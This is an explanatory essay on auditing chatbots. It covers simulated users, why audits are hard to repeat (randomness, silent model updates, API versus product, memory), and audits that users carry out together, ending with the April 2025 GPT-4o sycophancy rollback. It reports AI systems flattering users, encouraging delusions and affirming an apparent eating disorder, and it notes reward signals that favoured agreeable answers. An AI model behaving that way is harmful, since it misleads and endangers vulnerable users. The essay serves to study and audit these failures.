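To test a simulated user directly, researchers need real people who have done the same task. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with nine language models. The workers either worked on a maths problem or wrote a document with the model's help. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes, and the workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10 at the end. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the same assistants.

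GPT-4o imitated users poorly without a detailed profile. In the maths task it wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote about 16, and it was too polite and explained its reasoning in full. Dou and colleagues attribute this to its training as an assistant rather than a user. When they gave it a profile of a real worker's habits, its messages in the maths task shrank to about 24 words.

Its ratings also moved closer to the workers'. The researchers divided the conversations into 27 groups, such as all those with one model on problems of one difficulty, and compared how people and simulators ranked the groups. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated maths conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

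This is probably good enough for a company making a first comparison of assistants. It is weaker support for audits like *AI Pandering*, for two reasons. Dou and colleagues based each profile on a real conversation by the person it described, whereas an auditor who invents a populist user has no such conversation to work from. Group averages also hide how much individuals differ. In 35% of pairs of workers who tackled the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer.

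When simulating users, GPT-4o followed a profile's instructions on how to interact less well as the profile got longer. It also had trouble making grammar mistakes and writing in fragments, even when the profile called for them.

### Staying in character and behaving like a person

A simulated user can follow its profile exactly and still not behave as a person of that kind would. Researchers can check whether it follows the profile by reading the transcript, but they need data on real people to judge whether its behavior is realistic.

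Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaEval*, tested whether simulated users stay consistent with their personas. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 50 personas for each of several applications, including a chatbot that recommends beauty products. People rated how well each conversation fitted its persona on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scores were mostly high. Liu and colleagues left the comparison with real users for later work, so the scores don't show whether real nail technicians, for example, would talk like the simulated ones.

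Simulators also have trouble keeping to a speaking style. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had ten models play eight invented types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with customer-service agents. They then tested whether a program could tell the customers apart by their writing. The program did little better than chance when the instructions described each customer's personality in the usual way, but moderately well when the instructions specified how often the customer should hedge, apologise or use capitals.

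Newer and more capable models were not reliably better at this. Konnelly and colleagues also found that keeping to the style didn't make the customers sound natural. They cite research in which simulated personas slid back towards a standard assistant's voice in long conversations, which is a particular problem because studies of long conversations need simulators most. Bisbee and colleagues checked their simulated users for drift, and GPT-4o judged that the users held their positions in more than 85% of conversations under most conditions. But the check covered only opinions, not voice, and GPT-4o was also the model being tested in ChatGPT.

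Surveys allow simulated respondents to be compared directly with real ones, whose answers are on record. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They asked two small open models to answer as particular American respondents, described by age, income, religion and five other attributes. They also asked the models the same questions without any description.

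The descriptions barely helped. Random guessing matched the real person's answer 27.3% of the time. Llama 2 matched 37.0% without a description and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3 went from 39.1% to 39.8%. The descriptions mostly changed which people's answers the models got wrong. Llama 2 became more accurate for people on low incomes (34.7% to 36.6%) and less accurate for those on middle incomes (37.9% to 36.7%). The largest changes tended to be in the smallest groups, where chance has the most influence.

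Stronger models might do better, and answering a survey differs from holding a conversation. Still, a researcher comparing simulated groups could mistake a simulation error for a difference between real people.

### Simulated customers for agents

Simulated users are even more useful for testing agents, because a simulated customer can use a mock booking system without taking tables from real diners. Developers can also watch the whole system, including the agent's actions between messages.

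For *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built 806 tasks in six fields, including customer service, and tested 20 models on them. In a customer-service case, the agent has a company policy and a set of tools, and the simulated customer has a problem and a private profile. The agent has to talk to the customer to find out what she wants. The researchers gave different customers the same problem and began their conversations with the same opening question and first reply, so that later differences came mainly from the customer. They checked whether the agent had handled the case and used its tools as the policy required. They separately scored whether the agent had met the needs the customer expressed and whether the simulator had stayed in character.

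Agents that completed the task didn't always meet the customer's needs. The rankings also depended on the field. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average for completing tasks, but Gemini 3.8 scored higher in customer service, with 94 points to 86.

Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, used simulated users to test an assistant that could change a car's route. They created 50 pairs of users. The two users in each pair differed only in whether they volunteered their preferences or waited for the assistant to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant met the preferences of users who volunteered them more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points depending on which of three models played the users. If real drivers are similar, the assistant will choose for those who wait to be asked and never are. The width of that range is also a reason not to rely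 on any single figure.

In another of their studies, simulated clients compared two revisions of a business contract. Clients given profiles favoured one revision by 17 points, while those without profiles favoured the other by 16. The researchers also assembled the prompts differently in the two conditions, so the profiles may not explain the whole reversal. They present their results as hypotheses to test on people. Konnelly and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that found tests with simulated users can misrepresent how well an agent would do with real ones.

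### Reliance

None of these tests follows a user long enough to show her coming to depend on an agent. An office manager who lets an agent book halls for staff parties might check every booking at first, skim the next few and, after twenty good ones, approve them unread. The agent would then have more control over the choice of hall, although its instructions hadn't changed.

A simulated manager starts each test with the same instructions and no memory of twenty good bookings. It is never late for another meeting and can't forget how to compare halls. Dou and colleagues tested only single sessions and suggest studying several in future work. Simulating several sessions would still require a rule for how trust grows. Researchers could write in the instructions that the manager is busy and has been happy with the agent so far, but the result would largely repeat their own guess about how busy,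 happy people behave.

Using the same simulator for both jobs raises a deeper problem. Bisbee and colleagues needed users who never changed their minds, because otherwise they couldn't have told whether the chatbot had moved towards the user or the user towards the chatbot. A study of reliance examines how users change, so it needs simulated users who can change.

Developers can still use simulated users to test how an agent treats someone who has stopped checking its work. They could simulate a manager who approves everything and see whether the agent mentions the steps at the entrance before it pays the deposit. Researchers would have to follow real managers to find out how many come to approve everything, and how quickly.

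## Can a chatbot audit be repeated with the same result?

An auditor who repeats a chatbot audit can expect a similar result only if she collects enough answers, the company hasn't changed the model, and she uses the same product with the same kind of account. Often at least one of these conditions isn't met. In one case, a model that mostly encouraged deluded users in August mostly resisted them by October. Most of the audits described so far tested each chatbot during a single period, and several used an API, so their results may not be repeatable either.

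### Randomness and the number of runs

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every token it knows a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for the probability of drawing token i:

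P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose the software is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. An early choice can also influence all the later ones. If the first "ece" project that ChatGPT suggests is a circuit, the other four will probably be engineering projects too.

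Lowering the temperature doesn't remove all the variation. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, slightly alters the model's scores for possible next words. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the returned probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

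How repeatable an audit is depends on what the auditor counts. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put the same health questions to GPT-5.4 three times each, with web search switched on. Only about 17–18% of the webpages cited in either of two answers to the same question appeared in both, while the overlap for diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts was about 62%. An agent that begins by searching the web would face the same variation. An office manager's agent that finds different halls each time it searches may book a different one each time, even though nothing about the manager has changed.

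The auditor can deal with randomness by collecting more answers, and she can calculate in advance how many she needs. Suppose a chatbot tells 50% of users with one persona to see a doctor, and 70% of users with another. She first chooses a *significance level*, the risk she accepts of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, which is usually 5%. She then chooses the *power*, her chance of detecting the difference if it does exist, which is usually 80%. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of runs per persona:

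n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.7, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or just over 90, so she needs 91 runs for each persona. With 20 runs each, she would detect the difference about a quarter of the time. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, and telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 per persona.

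The formula assumes a single planned comparison. An auditor who makes 24 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if none of the pairs differs. The formula also assumes that the audit concerns one particular question. To make a claim about health advice in general, she should spread her runs over many questions, as OpenAI's researchers did in their test of names, and check whether the difference holds across them.

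### Models that change without notice

More runs don't help if the company replaces the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to this by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, this approach takes thousands of queries, and the versions were openly identified as different. A change is harder for an auditor to notice when the model's name stays the same, as it did when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025.

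*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in October 2025 through an API address that, according to OpenAI, always leads to the version currently used in ChatGPT. It compared the results with mid-August tests from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark created by one of the paper's co-authors, using the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour predominated by a similar margin.

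A change in the test itself could also have caused the reversal. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, and the researchers reached it through an outside service, so its behaviour might have changed. But GPT-4o scored about the same on the same test in both months, which makes a change in GPT-5 the better explanation. Auditors rarely have such a comparison, and its usefulness here is a good reason to test a second model in any audit that someone may want to repeat.

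In 2025, two teams published cheaper ways to detect a changed model. The method of Chauvin and colleagues uses *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some APIs return for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. It works as follows:

1. Send the model one letter, ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this a number of times.
2. Do the same later, and average each token's log probability in each period.
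3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of averages are.
4. Shuffle all the samples into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups are almost never as far apart as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

One method for detecting changes to a model was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models, some only slightly different from the original. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Repeatedly asking the models 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the first method and $332 with the algebra questions.

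They then monitored 189 API endpoints, each one company's version of one model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Companies that host these models can alter them, though users might expect open-weight models to be the most stable. The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check their findings against. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

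Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. This is little evidence about ChatGPT, because the method needs log probabilities and the consumer product doesn't show them. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. The method also can't show whether a change comes from a new model or new hardware. They argue that any systematic change can affect reproducibility, so companies should disclose it whatever its cause.

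The other method needs only the text of the answers and the auditor's own copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the API 100 ordinary user requests, once each, and generate 100 answers to each request on their own copy. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words fall, then rank the API's answer to each request with the copy's 100 answers. If the API runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions. If its answers cluster in one part of the ranking, the models differ.

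The test reliably detected hidden instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It was worse at detecting compressed models, which companies use to save money. It often caught versions that stored each number in 4 bits, but it was unreliable on 8-bit versions, which stay closer to the original. Auditors can't use the test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because it requires a copy of the model.

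*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs neither a copy nor log probabilities. The tester asks a model many times to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The test is for customers who suspect that a reseller is substituting a cheaper model. Using 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper reports high detection rates with 250 requests per check. A check cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced.

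An auditor could use the same idea over time by taking one fingerprint on the first day of an audit and another on the day someone repeats it. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the company had replaced the model, because Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone can make the test report a difference. But it would be a reason not to treat the two rounds as tests of the same system.

### The API and the product people use

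Most auditors use the API because a script can send thousands of requests through it. The ChatGPT app adds standing instructions and stored memory, and it can also filter answers and, in sensitive conversations, switch to a different model. If these additions change the answers, an audit through the API can be repeatable and still be wrong about what users receive.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar subjects. In one, the user had slept for two hours and believed the lifts in his building were obeying his thoughts. The researchers used each message to start a 20-turn conversation with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, making 56 conversations. Kimi K2 played a trusting user who could be led into delusion but wasn't supposed to start it. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied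 every message by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

The table gives the average scores per reply.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

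GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, but the differences were small enough that chance could explain them. An audit through either the API or ChatGPT would have correctly found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, but the API audit would have found that harmful behaviour fell more than sixfold, compared with about threefold in ChatGPT.

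The evidence is thin in places, since each row rests on 14 conversations and the two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours. The result also depends on the length of the conversation. In the first turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions more through the API than in ChatGPT, but after turn 15 it did so about equally in both. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help to a similar extent overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A five-turn audit would have favoured GPT-4o on this measure, although a user who is getting worse needs the referral later.

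Two studies from September 2026 show that the problem extends beyond delusional conversations. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching API models on nine benchmarks. They used new accounts with memory switched off and asked each question five times through the chatbot and five times through the API. They sent matching requests within seconds of each other so that no update could come between them.

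The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and its results were more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API, compared with 94.8% in the chat products. The largest gaps were on a sycophancy test that pairs posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly with rewritten versions that reverse the moral situation. A chatbot that sides with the writer both times is flattering them. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this for 72.6% of pairs through the API, but for only 44.2% in the Claude product.

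Claude Haiku 4.5 looked better through the API, while GPT-4o looked worse through it in the Princeton audit. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount or rely on API rankings. The seven systems' rankings through the API and in the chat products had an average correlation of only 0.52, though they matched better on tests where the systems' scores were far apart.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the gap between the API models and the chat products by giving the API models publicly circulated copies of the companies' standing instructions. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as the chat products' answers, but the average absolute accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, and changing how long the models reasoned mattered in only one of eight tests. The researchers can't confirm that the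 companies use the same model in the API and the chat products, so the layers around the model may not explain the whole gap.

The health study suggests that findings about medical content are more likely to carry over between ChatGPT and the API than findings about the length of answers or how they end. Pu and colleagues compared the two routes on 50 questions that patients had posted online. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were longer (377 words to 268) and more often ended with an invitation to continue, such as a request for more details (98% of runs, compared with 71% through the API). With GPT-5.4, these invitations were more common through the API (99%, compared with 67% in ChatGPT). The medical content differed much less. For both models, an answer from ChatGPT and one from the API shared almost as many medical concepts as two answers from the same route.

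An auditor may therefore be able to use the API to find out which conditions a chatbot mentions, at least for single questions like these, but has to test the product to find out how much it encourages people to keep talking. In persona audits, the difference between the API and the product might cancel out if it affects both personas equally, but none of these three studies tested that.

Pu and colleagues' study shows how quickly a product audit becomes impossible to repeat. They collected their main data in April 2026. When they returned in August to test ChatGPT Health, a new part of ChatGPT for medical questions, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT, so they could test only GPT-5.3. Health switched on for only the 42 of the 50 questions that were not about someone else's health.

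### Accounts with a memory

All three of those studies kept memory out of their tests. Real users often have memory on, and Gemini can also draw on their search history. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model different inputs, and neither can see everything the model receives.

To find out how much this matters, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. Each person logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prepared questions and copied the answers back. Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations, such as films or companies, and the other four came from benchmarks on medicine and ethics. The researchers also put the questions to the same models through the API with no information about a user, which they call *offline* evaluation.

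Real accounts produced far more varied answers than offline runs. When asked for companies the user might like, the offline GPT-4o mini named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. On one medical question with four options, real accounts gave all four answers between them, while offline runs gave fewer.

The researchers then tried three kinds of sock puppet, to see whether an auditor could imitate real users through the API:

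- The *History* puppet placed a stranger's earlier conversation, chosen at random from the WildChat collection, before the question.
- The *RAG* puppet, named after retrieval-augmented generation, did the same with a conversation whose subject was close to the question.
- The *Profile* puppet gave the model a short description of an invented user, such as a village mayor who wants better public health services, along with a few personal details.

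The Profile puppet came closest to the real accounts. It was the only puppet whose answers to that medical question varied nearly as much as theirs, although it answered correctly more often. On recommendations, its answers tended to vary even more than those of real users. But a puppet can match the amount of variety without matching its content. A hundred invented profiles might produce as many company names as a hundred real customers, but different ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo therefore call profiles promising only if auditors match them to the real distribution of users.

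The comparison has other weaknesses. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 806 dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in, so those who finished may be more comfortable than most with sharing their data. ChatGPT users were also told to switch memory on. A real account differs from an API call in more than memory, because it includes the product's other layers. The study therefore can't show how much of the variety came from personalization, but it does show that results from a single blank account can be a poor guide to what a population of users receives.

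Personalization can have more serious consequences than a different list of companies. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health advice to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. An audit with memory switched off could not reproduce such a case. Blank accounts make an audit easier to repeat but leave out personalization, while real accounts change every time their owners use them. The best compromise is probably a set of invented profiles that other auditors can reuse, checked against a smaller sample of real accounts.

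### What an auditor can still claim

Comparisons are safest when made at the same time. If an auditor alternates between two personas in the same product during the same week, an update will affect both, so any difference between them can't be due to timing. Comparing this year's audit with last year's gives much weaker evidence, unless the auditor also tested a second model both times and its results were stable. None of these studies could support a claim about what "ChatGPT" does unless the claim specifies the date and product.

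She can also choose measures that vary less. Findings about medical content held up better across routes than findings about tone. Large differences are also more likely than small ones to survive a change of route. The gap Rufus showed when shoppers left out "is" was far larger than any of the average gaps between API and product described above. Many persona effects are only a few points, and a different route could easily hide or reverse them.

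Whoever repeats the audit needs to know exactly what the first auditor did. The record should include at least:

- The *date* of every run, because a study that lasts two months may include an update.
- The *surface*, meaning the API, website or app, with the model name shown, the subscription, and any tools that were on.
- The *account state*, including saved memories, custom instructions and earlier conversations, or the fact that there were none.
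- The *number of runs* for each question and persona, with the full text of every answer, so that others can score them in a new way.

Collecting enough runs in a consumer product takes time. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering their bot defences. At that pace, asking 50 questions 91 times for each of two personas would take more than a week of continuous querying. They also warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their chat products, which could stop other researchers from repeating the audit.

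An agent's bookings change the starting conditions for the next run, so the auditor would also have to record which halls were free and what they cost, or reset a mock booking system between runs.

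## What can users discover by auditing a chatbot together?

Users can find a fault that the company's own tests missed, sometimes within days of a release. They are much less able to work out what caused it, how common it is or who it harmed. They mostly report faults that annoy them, so faults they enjoy may go unreported. All of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, then began withdrawing it three days later.

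### How ordinary use becomes an audit

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this kind of audit in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. They define it as the ways users detect, understand or question a system's harmful behaviour while using it in daily life. The participants in an everyday audit decide what to test next, often in a public discussion, whereas researchers assign the tasks in a crowdsourced audit.

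Shen and colleagues describe four phases, which users may go through out of order or abandon partway. One of their main examples is the program that Twitter used to crop wide pictures into previews:

1. *Initiation.* Someone stumbles on a fault. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the user, who has lighter skin.
2. *Awareness raising.* He tweeted about it, and thousands of people joined the discussion.
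3. *Hypothesizing and testing.* He swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed him. Others put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the program preferred McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, so a user exchanged the ties. McConnell still appeared.
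4. *Remediation.* Newspapers covered the story, Twitter apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the cropping program.

The tie test follows the same logic as a matched-persona audit, but the users got there by arguing with each other.

Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues think such tests miss faults because testers can't foresee every use of a system and may lack the background to recognise a harm. They cite a team that spent many months reducing racial and gender bias in an image-captioning system. After the launch, the team learned that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

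Users can be right about a flaw in a system and still get little attention. Guests on Booking.com discovered that a hotel scored 2.5 out of 10 even when they gave it the lowest mark on every question. They could tell each other about this only in their hotel reviews, and it got little publicity, although the company later lowered the minimum to 1. Business owners on Yelp had a discussion forum, where they accused the company of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They got far more publicity and went to court, but never proved the accusation.

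Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media. Audits that failed without attracting attention are missing, so the collection can't show how often users succeed.

### Who does the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, examined 17,984 tweets from four cases. These were the Twitter cropping case; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people how an image classifier labelled their photographs, often offensively; Portrait AI, an app that turned photographs into 18th-century paintings and often made people of colour look white; and the Apple Card, a credit card that critics said gave women lower limits than their husbands.

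The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles, then trained a program on them to sort the rest. The table shows each role's share of the hand-sorted tweets and of the program-sorted tweets.

| Role | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesizing: explaining the fault or proposing a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Collecting evidence: posting a result or experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
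| Amplifying: sharing news or drawing others in | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualizing: relating the case to wider issues | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalating: reacting with emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The program was right about 88% of the time, so the smallest shares are unreliable. The "evidence" also includes many people who were just sharing their portraits. Still, it is clear that few participants proposed explanations or tests. Depending on the case, 86–94% of participants posted only once.

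Li and colleagues argue that even short, angry tweets are useful, because thousands of them together attract journalists and regulators. The cases fit this argument, but four are too few to prove it. The Portrait AI complaints drew no celebrities and little press, and the developer only added an apology to the app's description. The Apple Card complaints drew both, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days of the first one. About a year and a half later, it reported that it had found no illegal discrimination. Some critics thought its methods inadequate, but the complaints hadn't established discrimination either.

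### The GPT-4o update, day by day

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, come from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

- *24–25 April (Thursday and Friday).* OpenAI released the update to all users. It expected the change to be subtle and said little about what was different.
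- *By 26 April.* Altman had said that the update improved the model's personality but that it "glazes too much", which is slang for flattery. He promised a fix.
- *27 April.* After two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- *28 April.* OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then Altman had called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying".
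- *29 April.* Free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation.
- *2 May.* OpenAI published a longer one.

Users had meanwhile been posting examples. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) highlights a Reddit post in which someone proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, according to the post's title, advised investing $30,000. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

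In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second explanation was more specific. During training, several *reward signals* score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes, including ones to memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

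The two explanations are compatible, since a thumbs-up is a form of short-term feedback. But OpenAI called the second explanation an early assessment and published no results from training the model without each change, so outsiders can't check it.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had run its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It had also run an *A/B test*, giving a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one. The company compared the two groups' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the users with the new model seemed to like it.

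Some expert testers, employees who spend a long time talking to each new model, warned that an update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few people's impressions against the update's good numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

A *New York Times* investigation gives a different account of this. According to a summary in The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version won the A/B tests because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it to improve engagement. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts may describe different groups of employees. If the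 newspaper is right, though, the company had a specific warning, and its main failure was the decision to release the model rather than the testing.

### How users test for flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people on Reddit recognise sycophancy. Because many users would write "flattery" or "praise" instead of "sycophancy", the researchers searched r/ChatGPT for 73 terms drawn from research papers. They kept 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, with about 140,000 comments. These discussions took place after the rollback and mostly concern ChatGPT's behaviour in general.

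The researchers used *thematic analysis*. They read posts and comments, labelled what they found with 138 initial codes, and grouped related codes into themes such as harmful sycophancy. They then counted words associated with each theme to estimate how common it was. They found that some users relied on stock phrases, such as praise for the question in an answer's first line, while others ran tests:

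- *Posing as someone else.* One user wrote as an irrational and hostile character, whom ChatGPT accepted without criticism.
- *Proposing something bad.* The founder of a start-up suggested plans with weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported all of them.
- *Reframing the question.* Users asked the same thing in different tones and watched whether the answer changed to suit them.
- *Comparing versions and rivals.* Some put the same request to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Others compared releases of ChatGPT.

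These tests are home-made versions of the sock puppets and comparison models that researchers use. But nobody in the examples reports repeating a test dozens of times, and ChatGPT's answers can contradict each other by chance as well as through sycophancy.

Reframing a question also tends to change the information in it, not only its tone. One user warned that ChatGPT would advise against bananas if someone who had felt unwell after eating one asked whether they cause allergies, but would give a balanced answer to a neutral question. The first person has described a possible symptom, so a more cautious answer may be correct. Proposing a bad idea is a better test, because the user already knows what an honest answer would be.

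Comparing versions from memory is the least reliable technique. One user recalled that the April release had been objective and that ChatGPT became too agreeable after May, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's account. A formal check, such as a fingerprint of the model's random choices, could show that the model had changed but not whether the new version flattered users more.

### What the users established

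Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single example can prove from faults that only a comparison can reveal. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, one label was enough. But a researcher who suspected that searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements about arrest records had to search for many names and compare the results.

Users made both kinds of claim in April 2025, after an update to ChatGPT. A reply that celebrates an eating disorder is unacceptable even once, so users could prove the problem with one example. To prove that the update had made ChatGPT more flattering, they needed to compare it with the earlier version, which they no longer had. They were right, but this became certain only when OpenAI confirmed it.

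Users couldn't find the cause. Willison suspected an instruction in the system prompt to match the user's "vibe", and at least one Reddit user later blamed the same line. OpenAI never confirmed this. Its changes to the system prompt reduced the problem, but it still had to replace the model, which suggests any such instruction was at most part of the cause.

Users also couldn't tell how common the flattery was, because people post their most ridiculous examples and nobody outside OpenAI could count the ordinary conversations. OpenAI has described the ratings and usage data it collects, but it didn't report what share of conversations was affected in either of its explanations.

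Harm is even harder to assess, because people who believed the praise had no reason to complain. Some may never learn that it was empty, while others find out later. One Reddit user said ChatGPT had convinced them that a project would succeed, and that they lost all motivation when they learned the praise meant nothing.

The outcome depended almost entirely on OpenAI, because users could embarrass the company but could not withdraw the model themselves. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, perhaps because the story was already attracting journalists. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to explain even subtle updates. Users can check only the last of these promises. One user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that people had no way to know how the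 model differed from one day to the next.

### The fault people enjoy

Some ChatGPT users liked the update in trials, and some complained about it. Most users may have enjoyed the flattery while a minority objected loudly. Or people may have liked it at first and then tired of it, which would fit OpenAI's remark about how use changes over time. The published evidence doesn't show which happened. In either case, a company that relies on early ratings will tend to keep the flattery, and users will start an audit only when it becomes ridiculous.

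Milder flattery can last much longer. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of strange emails from people having incredible conversations with a chatbot that, they said, understood them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI restored the March version when it rolled back the update. In October, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT with simulated users who were drifting into delusion, and GPT-4o still often encouraged them. The rollback had removed the behaviour that people were mocking, but some behaviour that could harm users remained.

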